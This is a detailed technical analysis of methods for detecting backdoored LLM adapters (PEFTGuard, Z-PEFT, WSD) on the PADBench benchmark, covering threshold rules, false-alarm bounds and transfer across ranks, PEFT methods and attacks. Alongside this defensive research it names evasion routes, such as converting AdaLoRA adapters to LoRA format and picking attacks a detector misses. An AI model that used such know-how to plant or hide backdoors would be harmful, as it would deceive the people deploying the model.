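WSD sets its threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the highest clean validation score and the lowest poisoned one, which gave 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma. This is fair because it doesn't use the test adapters. But the threshold depends on only two adapters from a validation set of about 80 clean and 20 poisoned. The rule also assumes that future scores will have a gap in the same place.

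When scores overlap, WSD falls back on the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This gives the two rates equal weight, however rare backdoors are. Suppose one threshold flags every backdoored adapter and 10% of clean ones, while another flags 80% of backdoored adapters and no clean ones. Youden's J is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the rule picks the first. In a collection of 10,000 adapters with 10 backdoors, the first threshold detects two more backdoors than the second but raises 999 more false alarms.

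The rank experiment sets its threshold at the highest clean score in the calibration set, so it gives no false alarms among those adapters, but a new clean adapter can still exceed the threshold. If m clean calibration adapters and the new one come from the same distribution, each of the m + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(m + 1). The expected false positive rate is 20% with the experiment's four clean adapters at rank 16, and would be 1.2% with 80.

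Z-PEFT's accuracy figures depend on knowing how many test adapters are backdoored and flagging exactly that many. Pitzalis and colleagues say that this accuracy measures how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones and does not estimate accuracy in deployment.

This rule always produces equal numbers of false alarms and misses, because each clean adapter it flags takes the place of a backdoored one. In the in-domain test at rank 2048, for example, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 90%. These figures fit a test set of 10 clean and 10 backdoored adapters in which one clean adapter scored just above one backdoored adapter. Only one of the 100 clean-backdoored pairs would then be in the wrong order, but it would cause two errors among the 20 adapters.

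Accuracies for PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT are therefore not comparable when they come from different threshold rules. Suppose a detector scores every clean adapter in a balanced test set above every backdoored one, so that its AUROC is 0 whichever rule is used. If all the scores fall on the same side of 0.5, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 50%. Z-PEFT's rule would flag all the clean adapters and none of the backdoored ones, for an accuracy of 0%.

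### How many clean adapters a test needs

Even with a sensible threshold, a small test set gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarm in n independent clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

WSD had no false alarms on its 50 clean test adapters for each base model, which puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 5.8%, so the test can't rule out a detector that flags one clean adapter in 18. A single false alarm would have raised the bound to 9.1%. Combining the three base models gives no false alarms in 150 adapters and a bound of 2.0%, but that bound applies to the average of the three detectors, and any one of them could have a higher rate.

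Suppose a repository has 10,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored, and the detector catches all 10. If its false positive rate is at the upper bound of 5.8%, it also flags about 581 of the 9,990 clean adapters. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then 10/591, or about 1.7%. The true false positive rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test doesn't show that it is.

The following table repeats the calculation for larger test sets, again assuming no false alarms in the test.

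| Clean test adapters | Upper bound on false positive rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean adapters | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 581 | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 50% |

A builder therefore needs to test about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and even then half the flags could be wrong. PADBench has 5,900 clean adapters, but a standard condition has only 50 in its test set. A zero-shot test that holds out a whole condition, including its clean adapters, can use all 250. Most of the extra LoRA ranks have only 50 clean adapters each, so the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for any one of those ranks can't fall below 5.8%.

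Given these numbers, a benchmark should probably have many more clean test adapters than backdoored ones. Storage is manageable at low ranks, since 3,000 rank-16 adapters for Llama-2-7B would take up about 50 GB. The main difficulty is training them on enough different tasks to resemble the adapters people upload.

A high AUROC can't substitute for this test. Suppose 1% of clean adapters score above every backdoored adapter and the other 99% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a backdoored adapter also flags that 1% of clean ones, about 100 in the repository above, so precision can't exceed about 9%. Reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate would reveal the problem.

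### What the error bars leave out

Sun and colleagues report most of PEFTGuard's scores with a plus-or-minus value, such as 99.33% ± 0.47%. This value measures the spread between the classifier's three training runs and doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on few adapters. For example, a score of 100% ± 0% on 100 adapters means all three runs were perfect, but the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 3.0%.

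The bounds above also assume that the test adapters are independent draws from the population the defender will face. Adapters trained on overlapping data are not fully independent, and a public hub has a much wider variety of clean adapters than any benchmark condition, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

For a claim about unseen attacks in general, the number of attacks matters more than the number of adapters. A leave-one-out test with four attacks and hundreds of adapters per attack gives a fairly precise score for each attack, but only four examples of how the detector performs on a new one. If the detector succeeded on all four, and if they were a random sample of possible attacks, the same formula with n = 4 would give an upper bound of 53% on the share of attacks it fails on. The four in PADBench are well-known methods from the research literature, not a random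 sample, and an attacker can look for one that the detector misses.

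## Transfer to unseen ranks and fine-tuning methods

An adapter's rank is one number in its training configuration, so an attacker can easily change it. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both detect backdoors well at new ranks, at least for the one attack and one base model on which PADBench varies rank. They also work across LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. They fail on AdaLoRA, where they tend to rate clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

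### New ranks

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard only on rank-256 adapters and tested it on the eight other ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues held out one rank at a time and trained Z-PEFT on the remaining eight. All the results are therefore zero-shot except PEFTGuard's rank-256 result, which is in-domain.

| Rank | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUROC | Z-PEFT accuracy | Z-PEFT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
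| 8 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.0000 |
| 16 | 100% | 1.000 | 98.0% | 0.9992 |
| 32 | 99.3% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.0000 |
| 64 | 100% | 1.000 | 98.0% | 0.9996 |
| 128 | 98.7% | 0.998 | 98.0% | 0.9808 |
| 256 | 100% (in-domain) | 1.000 (in-domain) | 99.6% | 0.9999 |
| 512 | 99.0% | 0.999 | 98.0% | 0.9996 |
| 1024 | 98.7% | 0.995 | 100% | 1.0000 |
| 2048 | 96.0% | 0.995 | 92.0% | 0.9600 |

PEFTGuard's results are more impressive than Z-PEFT's, because it was trained on only one rank and its threshold was probably fixed at 0.5. Its scores evidently stay on the correct side of this threshold even when the rank falls from 256 to 8, whereas the simple statistic in the previous section needed a new threshold for each rank. Z-PEFT's accuracies can't show whether one threshold would work across ranks, because its threshold depends on the true number of backdoored adapters in each test set.

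Sun and colleagues write that detection declines above rank 256. The evidence for a steady decline is weak, because accuracy at ranks 512 and 1024 is no lower than at ranks 8 and 128. Accuracy is noticeably lower only at rank 2048, where the spread between PEFTGuard's three training runs is consistent with two, four and six errors among 100 adapters. Z-PEFT's lower AUROC at rank 128 is also less concerning than it appears. Its accuracy there corresponds to one false alarm and one miss, the same as at ranks 16 and 64, so the AUROC must be lower because one or both of those adapters received a badly wrong score.

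Both detectors are least accurate at rank 2048. For Z-PEFT, this rank is the hardest kind of extrapolation in the test, but that may not fully explain the lower accuracy. In its in-domain test, Z-PEFT's only errors on this attack were also at rank 2048, even though the training set included other adapters of that rank. The weakness has little practical importance because, at rank 2048, the adapter's two thin matrices together have as many entries as the 4096 by 4096 matrix they modify, so the attacker saves no parameters by using an adapter.

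Z-PEFT splits each update by attention head, which may help it with high ranks. One head's share of an update has 128 rows, so it has at most 128 nonzero singular values. Its maximum spectral entropy therefore rises from 2.08 at rank 8 to 4.85 at rank 128 and stays there at higher ranks. If a detector used the spectrum of the whole projection instead, the maximum would keep rising, reaching 7.62 at rank 2048.

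All these results come from LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B trained on toxic-backdoors-hard, where the difference between clean and backdoored adapters is unusually easy to learn. A detector might not transfer across ranks if the difference were subtler, and PADBench can't show whether it would.

### Why rank 256 gives both 0.9999 and 0.887

Pitzalis and colleagues also held out the rank-256 adapters in their mixed-pool experiment, which trains one detector on many datasets, attacks, PEFT methods and ranks. Z-PEFT's AUROC on these adapters was 0.887, compared with 0.9999 in the rank experiment.

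The test adapters appear to be the same in both cases. Z-PEFT's threshold rule produces equal numbers of false alarms and misses, so 99.6% accuracy requires at least 500 test adapters, with one error of each kind. The 83.2% mixed-pool accuracy also fits 500 adapters, with 42 errors of each kind. PADBench has exactly 500 rank-256 LoRA adapters for this attack, 250 clean and 250 backdoored.

The likely explanation is therefore the training set. In a third experiment, which helps narrow this down, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on the four other PEFT methods and tested it on LoRA. Its accuracy was 97.2%, which is again consistent with a test on these 500 adapters. The sizes in the table below assume the researchers used every matching adapter in PADBench.

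| Training set | Adapters | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA at eight other ranks, same attack | 800 | 99.6% | 0.9999 |
| Four other PEFT methods, same attack | 2,000 | 97.2% | 0.9956 |
| All of the above, plus other tasks and attacks | 6,300 | 83.2% | 0.887 |

Training on either of the smaller sets gives a nearly perfect ranking, and the mixed pool contains both. Unless the researchers changed something else between the experiments, the drop must therefore come from the other 3,500 adapters, which classify news and film reviews, answer questions or follow the instructions in toxic-backdoors-alpaca.

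More data can hurt here because Z-PEFT uses logistic regression, which gives each statistic one coefficient for all adapters. If high concentration in some attention head indicates a backdoor in news classifiers but not in instruction-following adapters, the coefficient has to be a compromise between the two. The added data also includes 2,500 backdoored adapters but only 1,000 clean ones, because the four attacks on each classification dataset share their clean adapters. The detector can thus reduce its training errors by treating signs of a classification task as signs of a backdoor. Its penalty on large coefficients might also have changed, since the researchers choose it separately for each training set.

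A simple test of these explanations would start with the 800 adapters from the rank experiment and add one task at a time, first with the penalty fixed and then with equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters.

The 0.887 is better evidence of the performance lost by using one simple detector for everything than of effective generalisation across ranks, which is how Pitzalis and colleagues interpret it. The pool already contained QLoRA and DoRA adapters at rank 256, and the rank experiment shows that the missing rank is easy to handle. The loss is considerable, with 42 of the 250 clean adapters flagged, a false positive rate of about 17%. Including examples of the target in training removes the problem, as Z-PEFT's in-domain AUROC on these adapters was 1.000, but a defender who faces an unfamiliar kind of adapter has no such examples.

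### New PEFT methods

PADBench includes adapters trained with five PEFT methods on the same dataset and base model. Sun and colleagues again trained PEFTGuard only on rank-256 LoRA adapters, while Pitzalis and colleagues held out each method in turn and trained Z-PEFT on the other four.

| Method | Rank | Average ASR | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUROC | Z-PEFT accuracy | Z-PEFT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
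| LoRA | 256 | 92.6% | 100% (in-domain) | 1.000 (in-domain) | 97.2% | 0.9956 |
| QLoRA | 256 | 79.6% | 100% | 1.000 | 97.2% | 0.9924 |
| DoRA | 256 | 78.7% | 99.3% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.0000 |
| LoRA+ | 8 | 64.4% | 99.0% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.0000 |
| AdaLoRA | 8 | 11.2% | 50.0% | 0.000 | 28.8% | 0.2628 |

The success on QLoRA is unsurprising, because QLoRA compresses the base model during training but produces an ordinary pair of matrices. LoRA+ is a slightly harder test, since the rank and the balance of learning rates differ from those in PEFTGuard's training examples. It is one of the few PADBench tests that change the training settings, and many TrojAI detectors were extremely sensitive to such changes. PEFTGuard made one error per 100 LoRA+ adapters. For DoRA, the low-rank part of the adapters apparently contained enough information to detect backdoors without DoRA's additional rescaling.

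These four methods are closely related, so the results don't show that either detector would work on the dozens of other methods in Hugging Face's library. AdaLoRA is also related to LoRA and produces a low-rank update, yet both detectors fail on it.

### What an AUROC of zero means

PEFTGuard's AUROC was 0.000 in all three training runs, which means that every clean AdaLoRA adapter in the test scored above every backdoored one. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because if the scores were unrelated to the labels, the probability of a complete reversal among 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters would be about 1 in 10²⁹. Its scores therefore reflect a real difference between the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

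The accuracy of 50% means that all the AdaLoRA adapters received the same label. Because their ranking is completely reversed, a threshold anywhere among the scores would make accuracy lower than 50%, and one between the two groups would make it zero. So, unlike the LoRA scores, the AdaLoRA scores all lie on one side of the threshold, and their order is reversed.

As an invented example of how both could happen, suppose a detector uses only spectral entropy and has learned from LoRA adapters to flag anything below 1.8.

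| | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA entropy | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| AdaLoRA entropy | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The detector labels both LoRA adapters correctly. It flags both AdaLoRA adapters because AdaLoRA generally produces lower entropy, and it scores the clean one as more suspicious because poisoning raised the entropy instead of lowering it. A good explanation of PEFTGuard's failure has to account for this reversal. A general difference in scale between LoRA and AdaLoRA could push all the scores across the threshold, but would not by itself change their order.

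Z-PEFT only partly reverses the ranking. Its AUROC of 0.263 is far below what chance would produce with 500 adapters, but it still scores the backdoored adapter higher in about a quarter of the pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter. Of the 250 highest-scoring adapters, which it flagged, 178 were clean and 72 were backdoored.

### Why a defender can't just reverse the scores

Subtracting each of PEFTGuard's AdaLoRA scores from 1 would raise its AUROC from 0.000 to 1.000. The defender would also need a new threshold, because all the scores would still lie on one side of 0.5 and accuracy would stay at 50%. Reversing Z-PEFT's scores would give a mediocre AUROC of 0.737.

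The larger problem is knowing when to reverse the scores. Reversing them for every adapter would ruin detection on LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. A defender could reverse them for AdaLoRA alone, but would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover that this is necessary, and with enough of those, training a new detector would be simpler. PEFTGuard achieves 100% accuracy when trained on AdaLoRA adapters. For the next unfamiliar method, the defender would again not know whether high scores indicate backdoored adapters, clean ones or neither.

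A useful compromise would be to train some clean adapters with the new method and flag any file whose score falls above or below their range. This would have caught all the backdoored adapters in PEFTGuard's AdaLoRA test, because they all scored below the lowest clean one. But a clean adapter for an unfamiliar task might also fall outside the range, and a two-sided rule can raise false alarms at either end.

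If a detector refused to score AdaLoRA files as a defence, an attacker could get around it by converting the adapter to LoRA format. An AdaLoRA file is easy to recognise because it stores three factors per update instead of LoRA's two, but an attacker can multiply two of the three together without changing the model's behaviour and upload the result as a LoRA adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues perform the same multiplication to prepare AdaLoRA adapters for Z-PEFT.

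### Possible causes

Both teams suspect that the cause is AdaLoRA's rank, which changes during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the changing rank leads to a different pattern of backdoor injection. Pitzalis and colleagues point out that stable rank, an estimate of how many directions in a matrix matter, is the most influential kind of statistic when Z-PEFT classifies AdaLoRA adapters.

This explanation is reasonable but untested. Stable rank was influential in a detector trained with labelled AdaLoRA adapters, so it helps separate backdoored adapters from clean ones when labels are available. That doesn't explain why a detector trained without those labels ranks them in the wrong order. Stable rank would also matter if AdaLoRA's different parameterisation changed the spectrum without any adaptation of the rank. Sun and colleagues don't report the schedule for removing directions,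 so it is unclear how much the rank adapted. Anyone with the files can check by counting how many stored strengths are zero in each matrix.

A second possible explanation is AdaLoRA's low attack success rate (ASR). Its backdoors work on only 11.2% of triggered inputs, compared with 58.5% for LoRA at the same rank. The detectors may rely on weight patterns that come with a working backdoor, which most of these adapters lack.

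However, a missing backdoor should make poisoned adapters look like clean ones, with an AUROC close to 0.5, and doesn't explain why they look cleaner than the clean ones. PEFTGuard's in-domain accuracy of 100% also shows that the poisoned training data changed the adapters' weights in a consistent way. The direction of this change may shift during training, and the AdaLoRA adapters may have stopped training before the backdoor became reliable. Too little training would then explain both the low ASR and the reversal.

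The results for other adapters can't settle this. Detection remained excellent at LoRA rank 8, where the ASR was 58.5%, so a moderately unreliable backdoor doesn't prevent detection. But no other group of Llama-2-7B adapters in PADBench has an average ASR near 11%.

Low rank alone is a poor explanation for failures to transfer. PEFTGuard scored an AUROC of 1.000 on both LoRA and LoRA+ at rank 8 after training only at rank 256. Z-PEFT also scored 1.000 on each when its training set excluded that rank or method.

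Sun and colleagues give the AdaLoRA formula but don't explain how they convert its three factors into PEFTGuard's input, so an error in reading the files is possible. Such an error would not explain the failure of Z-PEFT, which includes the third factor. It might help explain why one detector's reversal is complete and the other's is partial, although the detectors also differ in their inputs and training sets.

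Z-PEFT's in-domain results show that AdaLoRA doesn't need its own detector. When the training set included all five methods, the same logistic regression had an AUROC of 1.000 on each. Some weighting of its 49,152 statistics therefore ranks both AdaLoRA and LoRA adapters correctly, but training without AdaLoRA examples doesn't produce that weighting.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The main difficulty is that PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters differ from its rank-8 LoRA adapters in parameterisation, adaptive rank and attack success rate. A new experiment could vary these separately while keeping the base model, dataset, poisoning rate and rank the same.

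| Rank-8 method | ASR near 11% | ASR near 60% |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | New adapters needed | In PADBench, PEFTGuard AUROC 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA with the rank held fixed | New adapters needed | New adapters needed |
| AdaLoRA with adaptive rank | In PADBench, PEFTGuard AUROC 0.000 | New adapters needed |

The researchers would test the existing PEFTGuard classifier, trained on rank-256 LoRA, on every group. If the weak backdoor causes the reversal, the classifier should fail only on the three groups with low ASR. If adaptive rank causes it, the classifier should fail only on the two groups in the bottom row. Failure in both AdaLoRA rows would point to the parameterisation or how the classifier reads it. If two causes act together, the classifier might fail only on groups that have both.

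The obvious ways to match the ASR are to weaken the LoRA backdoors by stopping training early and to strengthen the AdaLoRA ones by training for longer or at a higher learning rate. Each group then needs its own clean adapters trained with the same settings, or the detector might separate backdoored from clean adapters by the amount of training. Weakening some LoRA backdoors by reducing the poisoning rate instead would help distinguish the effect of an unreliable backdoor from that of an undertrained adapter.

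With 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in each of the four missing groups, the experiment needs 400 new adapters. Each takes about 8 MB at rank 8, so they need little storage, and training them is a small job compared with training the 13,300 that Sun and colleagues produced. The researchers would first need the original training settings for the adapters. The PEFTGuard paper gives the detector's training settings, including a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of four, but not the adapters' learning rates or number of passes through the data. Those may be in the GitHub repository where Sun and colleagues released their code and data.

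An easier first step is to measure the ASR of each existing AdaLoRA adapter and compare it with the detector's score. An average of 11.2% could mean that nearly all the backdoors are weak, or that a few work well and the rest not at all. If a few work well and have higher scores than the rest, the low ASR becomes a more likely cause. The same comparison would help for the LoRA adapters, because their ASR on this dataset also varies between adapters.

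Adaptive AdaLoRA adapters with a high ASR matter most to a defender. The adapters that evaded PEFTGuard are of little use to an attacker because their backdoors usually fail. If reliable AdaLoRA backdoors also reverse the ranking, an attacker could evade the detector just by choosing a different PEFT method and converting the file.

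## Transfer to unseen attacks, tasks and base models

A defender can read an adapter's rank from the matrix shapes in its file but can't tell from the file which attack produced it. Transfer to unseen attacks therefore matters more to a defender than transfer to unseen ranks, and is also harder. A detector trained on one attack can miss every adapter made with another. Training on three attacks helps considerably, but false alarms remain far too common for screening a public hub. There is little evidence about transfer to new tasks and almost none about transfer to new base models.

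### Training on a single attack

Sun and colleagues trained a PEFTGuard classifier on each of the four AG News attacks and tested it on all four. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence to the news item and RIPPLES adds a rare word, while Syntactic and StyleBkd rewrite the whole text. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC, and the diagonal holds the in-domain results.

| Trained on | InsertSent | RIPPLES | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
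|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98.3%, 0.996 | 54.3%, 0.851 | 54.3%, 0.892 | 64.3%, 0.965 |
| RIPPLES | 50.0%, 0.670 | 100%, 1.000 | 50.0%, 0.722 | 50.0%, 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 61.3%, 0.845 | 56.7%, 0.828 | 99.3%, 0.998 | 95.3%, 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 50.0%, 0.718 | 50.0%, 0.795 | 50.0%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

Only one of the 12 transfers works without adjustment. The classifier trained on Syntactic correctly labels 95.3% of the StyleBkd test set, but the one trained on StyleBkd gets only 50% on Syntactic. The other accuracies range from 50% to 64.3%.

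Nearly all the errors are probably missed backdoors. The four attacks share their clean adapters, and every classifier was at least 98% accurate in-domain, so each should label the clean adapters correctly here too. If so, a classifier with 50% accuracy caught none of the backdoored adapters, and one with 64.3% caught about 29% of them.

The classifiers rank adapters more accurately than they label them. The classifier trained on InsertSent has an AUROC of 0.965 on StyleBkd, so it scores most StyleBkd adapters above the clean ones. But it still labels most of them clean because their scores fall below its threshold.

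Transfer depends heavily on the training attack. The average AUROC on the other three attacks is 0.903 after training on InsertSent, 0.886 for Syntactic, 0.787 for StyleBkd and 0.685 for RIPPLES. The RIPPLES and StyleBkd classifiers were perfect in-domain but transferred worst. Perhaps these two attacks each leave an obvious attack-specific pattern, so the classifier can detect them without learning what backdoors have in common, but four attacks are too few to test this.

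### Three attacks, contrastive training and averaged classifiers

To improve transfer, Sun and colleagues trained on three attacks at a time, added a contrastive loss and averaged the parameters of three classifiers.

Ordinary training only requires the three kinds of backdoored adapter to end up on the same side of a boundary, and the classifier could recognise each by a different clue. A supervised contrastive loss also rewards the network for giving them similar internal representations. In its standard form, the loss for adapter i is

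Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ ln [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/t) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/t)],

where zᵢ is the adapter's representation, scaled to length 1, and t is a constant called the temperature. The index p runs over the set P of other adapters in the batch with the same label, and a runs over all the other adapters in the batch.

Suppose a batch holds a RIPPLES adapter, a StyleBkd adapter and two clean ones, and t = 1. If the RIPPLES adapter has a similarity of 0.1 to the StyleBkd adapter and 0.8 to each clean one, its loss is 1.61. If training swaps these two values, the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore favors features that different attacks share, which seem more likely to appear in a fourth attack.

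Averaging parameters works only if the classifiers use the same neuron order. For example, the two-neuron network described earlier, 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x), has two equivalent weight lists, (2, −1, 3, 5) and (−1, 2, 5, 3), which average to (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4). At x = −1, the network outputs 5 with either list but 0 with the average. The three PEFTGuard classifiers presumably started from the same weights, since averaging improved their results.

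The table compares the new method's accuracy and AUROC with the highest accuracy and highest AUROC of any single-attack classifier. The last column shows how the averaged classifier did on the three attacks it was trained on.

| Held-out attack | Best from one attack | Three attacks, new method | New method on its training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 61.3%, 0.845 | 93%, 0.922 | 93%, 0.966 |
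| RIPPLES | 56.7%, 0.851 | 90%, 0.946 | 94%, 0.999 |
| Syntactic | 54.3%, 0.892 | 91%, 0.993 | 100%, 1.000 |
| StyleBkd | 95.3%, 0.986 | 95%, 0.989 | 95%, 0.990 |

Accuracy on the unseen attack rises to between 90% and 95%, a large improvement for every target except StyleBkd. But three of the four averaged classifiers score only 93% to 95% on their own training attacks, compared with at least 98.3% for the single-attack classifiers.

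Sun and colleagues also tested partial versions of the method with Syntactic held out.

| Training attacks | Classifiers averaged | Contrastive loss | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | 3 | Yes | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | Yes | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | 3 | Yes | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three | 1 | Yes | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three | 3 | No | 74% | 0.936 |
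| All three | 2 | Yes | 85% | 0.988 |
| All three | 3 | Yes | 91% | 0.993 |

Training on two attacks is enough to reach an AUROC of 0.97 if one of them is StyleBkd, the other attack that rewrites the whole text. Without StyleBkd, the AUROC is 0.815, lower than the 0.892 from ordinary training on InsertSent alone. The variety of attacks in the training set therefore seems to matter more than their number.

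From the second-best pair of attacks to the full method, accuracy rises from 57% to 91% but AUROC rises by only 0.022, so the extra attack and the averaging mainly move the scores to the correct side of the threshold. That is useful, but the method doesn't guarantee that a fifth attack's scores would also fall on the correct side. The ablation also doesn't test three attacks without either of the other changes, so the effect of the extra data alone is unknown.

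Sun and colleagues chose Syntactic for this ablation because they considered it the hardest target. Syntactic is the hardest by accuracy, but InsertSent has the lowest average AUROC in the single-attack tests (0.744, against 0.821 for Syntactic). InsertSent also has the lowest AUROC under the new method, so it would have been a harder test.

### Auditing the comparison with Z-PEFT

Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same 12 single-attack transfers with Z-PEFT, the logistic regression on spectral statistics. They report a mean AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, with Z-PEFT scoring higher in 8 of the 12 pairs. They took the PEFTGuard figures from Sun and colleagues but appear to have copied them in the wrong orientation.

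Sun and colleagues put the training attacks in the columns of their table, and Pitzalis and colleagues put them in the rows. In their text, Sun and colleagues report 95.33% for the classifier trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd, and that number is in the Syntactic column. Pitzalis and colleagues write that training on three attacks improved Z-PEFT's AUROC on RIPPLES by 5.35 points over the best single-attack result, to 0.926. The single-attack result must therefore be about 0.872, which is the highest transfer score in the RIPPLES column, while the highest in the RIPPLES row is 0.903. The differences they report for the other three attacks also match the columns.

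The PEFTGuard figures are nevertheless in the same cells in both tables. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore compare Z-PEFT trained on InsertSent and tested on RIPPLES with PEFTGuard trained on RIPPLES and tested on InsertSent. The table below corrects this.

| Trained on | Tested on | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, corrected | PEFTGuard, as copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | RIPPLES | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.670 |
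| InsertSent | Syntactic | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.845 |
| InsertSent | StyleBkd | 0.882 | 0.965 | 0.718 |
| RIPPLES | InsertSent | 0.903 | 0.670 | 0.851 |
| RIPPLES | Syntactic | 0.776 | 0.722 | 0.828 |
| RIPPLES | StyleBkd | 0.894 | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Syntactic | InsertSent | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.892 |
| Syntactic | RIPPLES | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.722 |
| Syntactic | StyleBkd | 0.959 | 0.986 | 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | InsertSent | 0.952 | 0.718 | 0.965 |
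| StyleBkd | RIPPLES | 0.872 | 0.795 | 0.662 |
| StyleBkd | Syntactic | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.986 |

The means don't change, because transposing the table only rearranges its 12 numbers. Z-PEFT coincidentally still wins eight pairs. PEFTGuard now wins the four pairs that transfer from InsertSent and Syntactic to each of RIPPLES and StyleBkd. It won only one of these before the correction.

The corrected table shows a pattern that the error hid: which method does better depends on the training attack. Z-PEFT wins all six pairs with RIPPLES or StyleBkd as the training attack, with an average AUROC of 0.899 to PEFTGuard's 0.736. With InsertSent or Syntactic, PEFTGuard wins four of the six pairs and has the higher average, 0.895 to 0.845. Z-PEFT's overall lead therefore comes from RIPPLES and StyleBkd, the training attacks from which PEFTGuard learned the least transferable features.

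Both detectors transfer best between Syntactic and StyleBkd, with an AUROC averaged over the two directions of 0.978 for Z-PEFT and 0.918 for PEFTGuard. Both attacks rewrite the whole text, so they may well change the weights in similar ways, although a detector could also be recognising adapters trained on machine-rewritten text. PEFTGuard transfers less well between InsertSent and RIPPLES, even though both insert words, with an average AUROC of 0.761.

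### Leaving out one attack

Pitzalis and colleagues next trained each detector on three AG News attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table also lists the AUROCs that Sun and colleagues obtained with contrastive training and averaging.

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
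| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT beats the PEFTGuard baseline by a wide margin, but the baseline is weak. Its scores suggest it had not finished learning when it reached the 24-hour limit. For every target, it did worse than the best PEFTGuard classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on a single attack. With Syntactic held out, the baseline's AUROC was 0.850, while Sun and colleagues' unaveraged classifier with contrastive loss, trained on the same three attacks, reached 0.972.

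PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT seem to perform about equally well. PEFTGuard's published mean is higher (0.963 against 0.943), but the two teams probably used different test sets, and the whole difference comes from Syntactic, the attack on which Sun and colleagues compared versions of their method. On the other three attacks, PEFTGuard averages 0.952 and Z-PEFT averages 0.955. Z-PEFT needs half an hour of training on ordinary processors, while PEFTGuard needs three long training runs.

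Training Z-PEFT on more attacks doesn't always improve it. Training on StyleBkd alone gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Syntactic, but adding InsertSent and RIPPLES reduced it to 0.910. As in the mixed pool, what a linear classifier learns from one kind of adapter can interfere with what it learns from another. But the defender doesn't know which single attack would be best, and on average training on three attacks is clearly better than training on one, with a mean AUROC of 0.943 instead of 0.872.

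An AUROC of 0.943 still allows many false alarms. Z-PEFT's accuracies in this test were 93.1%, 89.3%, 90.4% and 96.8%. Each matches an even number of errors among 375 adapters, which suggests a test set of 250 backdoored and 125 clean ones. Z-PEFT's threshold rule produces equal numbers of false alarms and misses, so Z-PEFT would have wrongly flagged 13, 20, 18 and 6 of the clean adapters, a false positive rate of 5% to 16%.

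### New tasks and the Alpaca result

Pitzalis and colleagues also held out conditions from their mixed pool of datasets, attacks, PEFT methods and ranks. For the four AG News attacks, Z-PEFT's AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.998, with a mean of 0.938, almost the same as when it was trained on AG News alone. If the pool still contained the IMDB version of each held-out attack, those examples helped very little.

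Z-PEFT did much worse on toxic-backdoors-alpaca, with an AUROC of 0.635 and an accuracy of 64%. If the test included all 500 adapters in this condition, it flagged 90 of the 250 clean ones and missed 90 of the 250 backdoored ones. These adapters are not inherently difficult to classify, because Z-PEFT's in-domain AUROC on them was 1.000.

This failure is surprising because the pool had many similar adapters. Those trained on toxic-backdoors-hard use the same base model, and they also derive from the Alpaca instruction data and produce toxic text. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that different attack styles limit transfer. The triggers do differ, since one is a fixed word and the other is a sentence that varies.

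Another possible cause is the clean adapters. Holding out an AG News attack leaves clean AG News adapters in the training set, but the Alpaca test apparently excluded the clean Alpaca adapters from training too, so Z-PEFT had to classify an unfamiliar kind of clean adapter as well as an unfamiliar attack. One way to separate the causes is to add half of the clean Alpaca adapters to the training set, but no backdoored ones, and test on the remaining Alpaca adapters. If the AUROC recovers, most of the difficulty was in recognising normal training on a new dataset. A defender could then solve much of the problem by training clean adapters for more tasks, without having to guess the attack.

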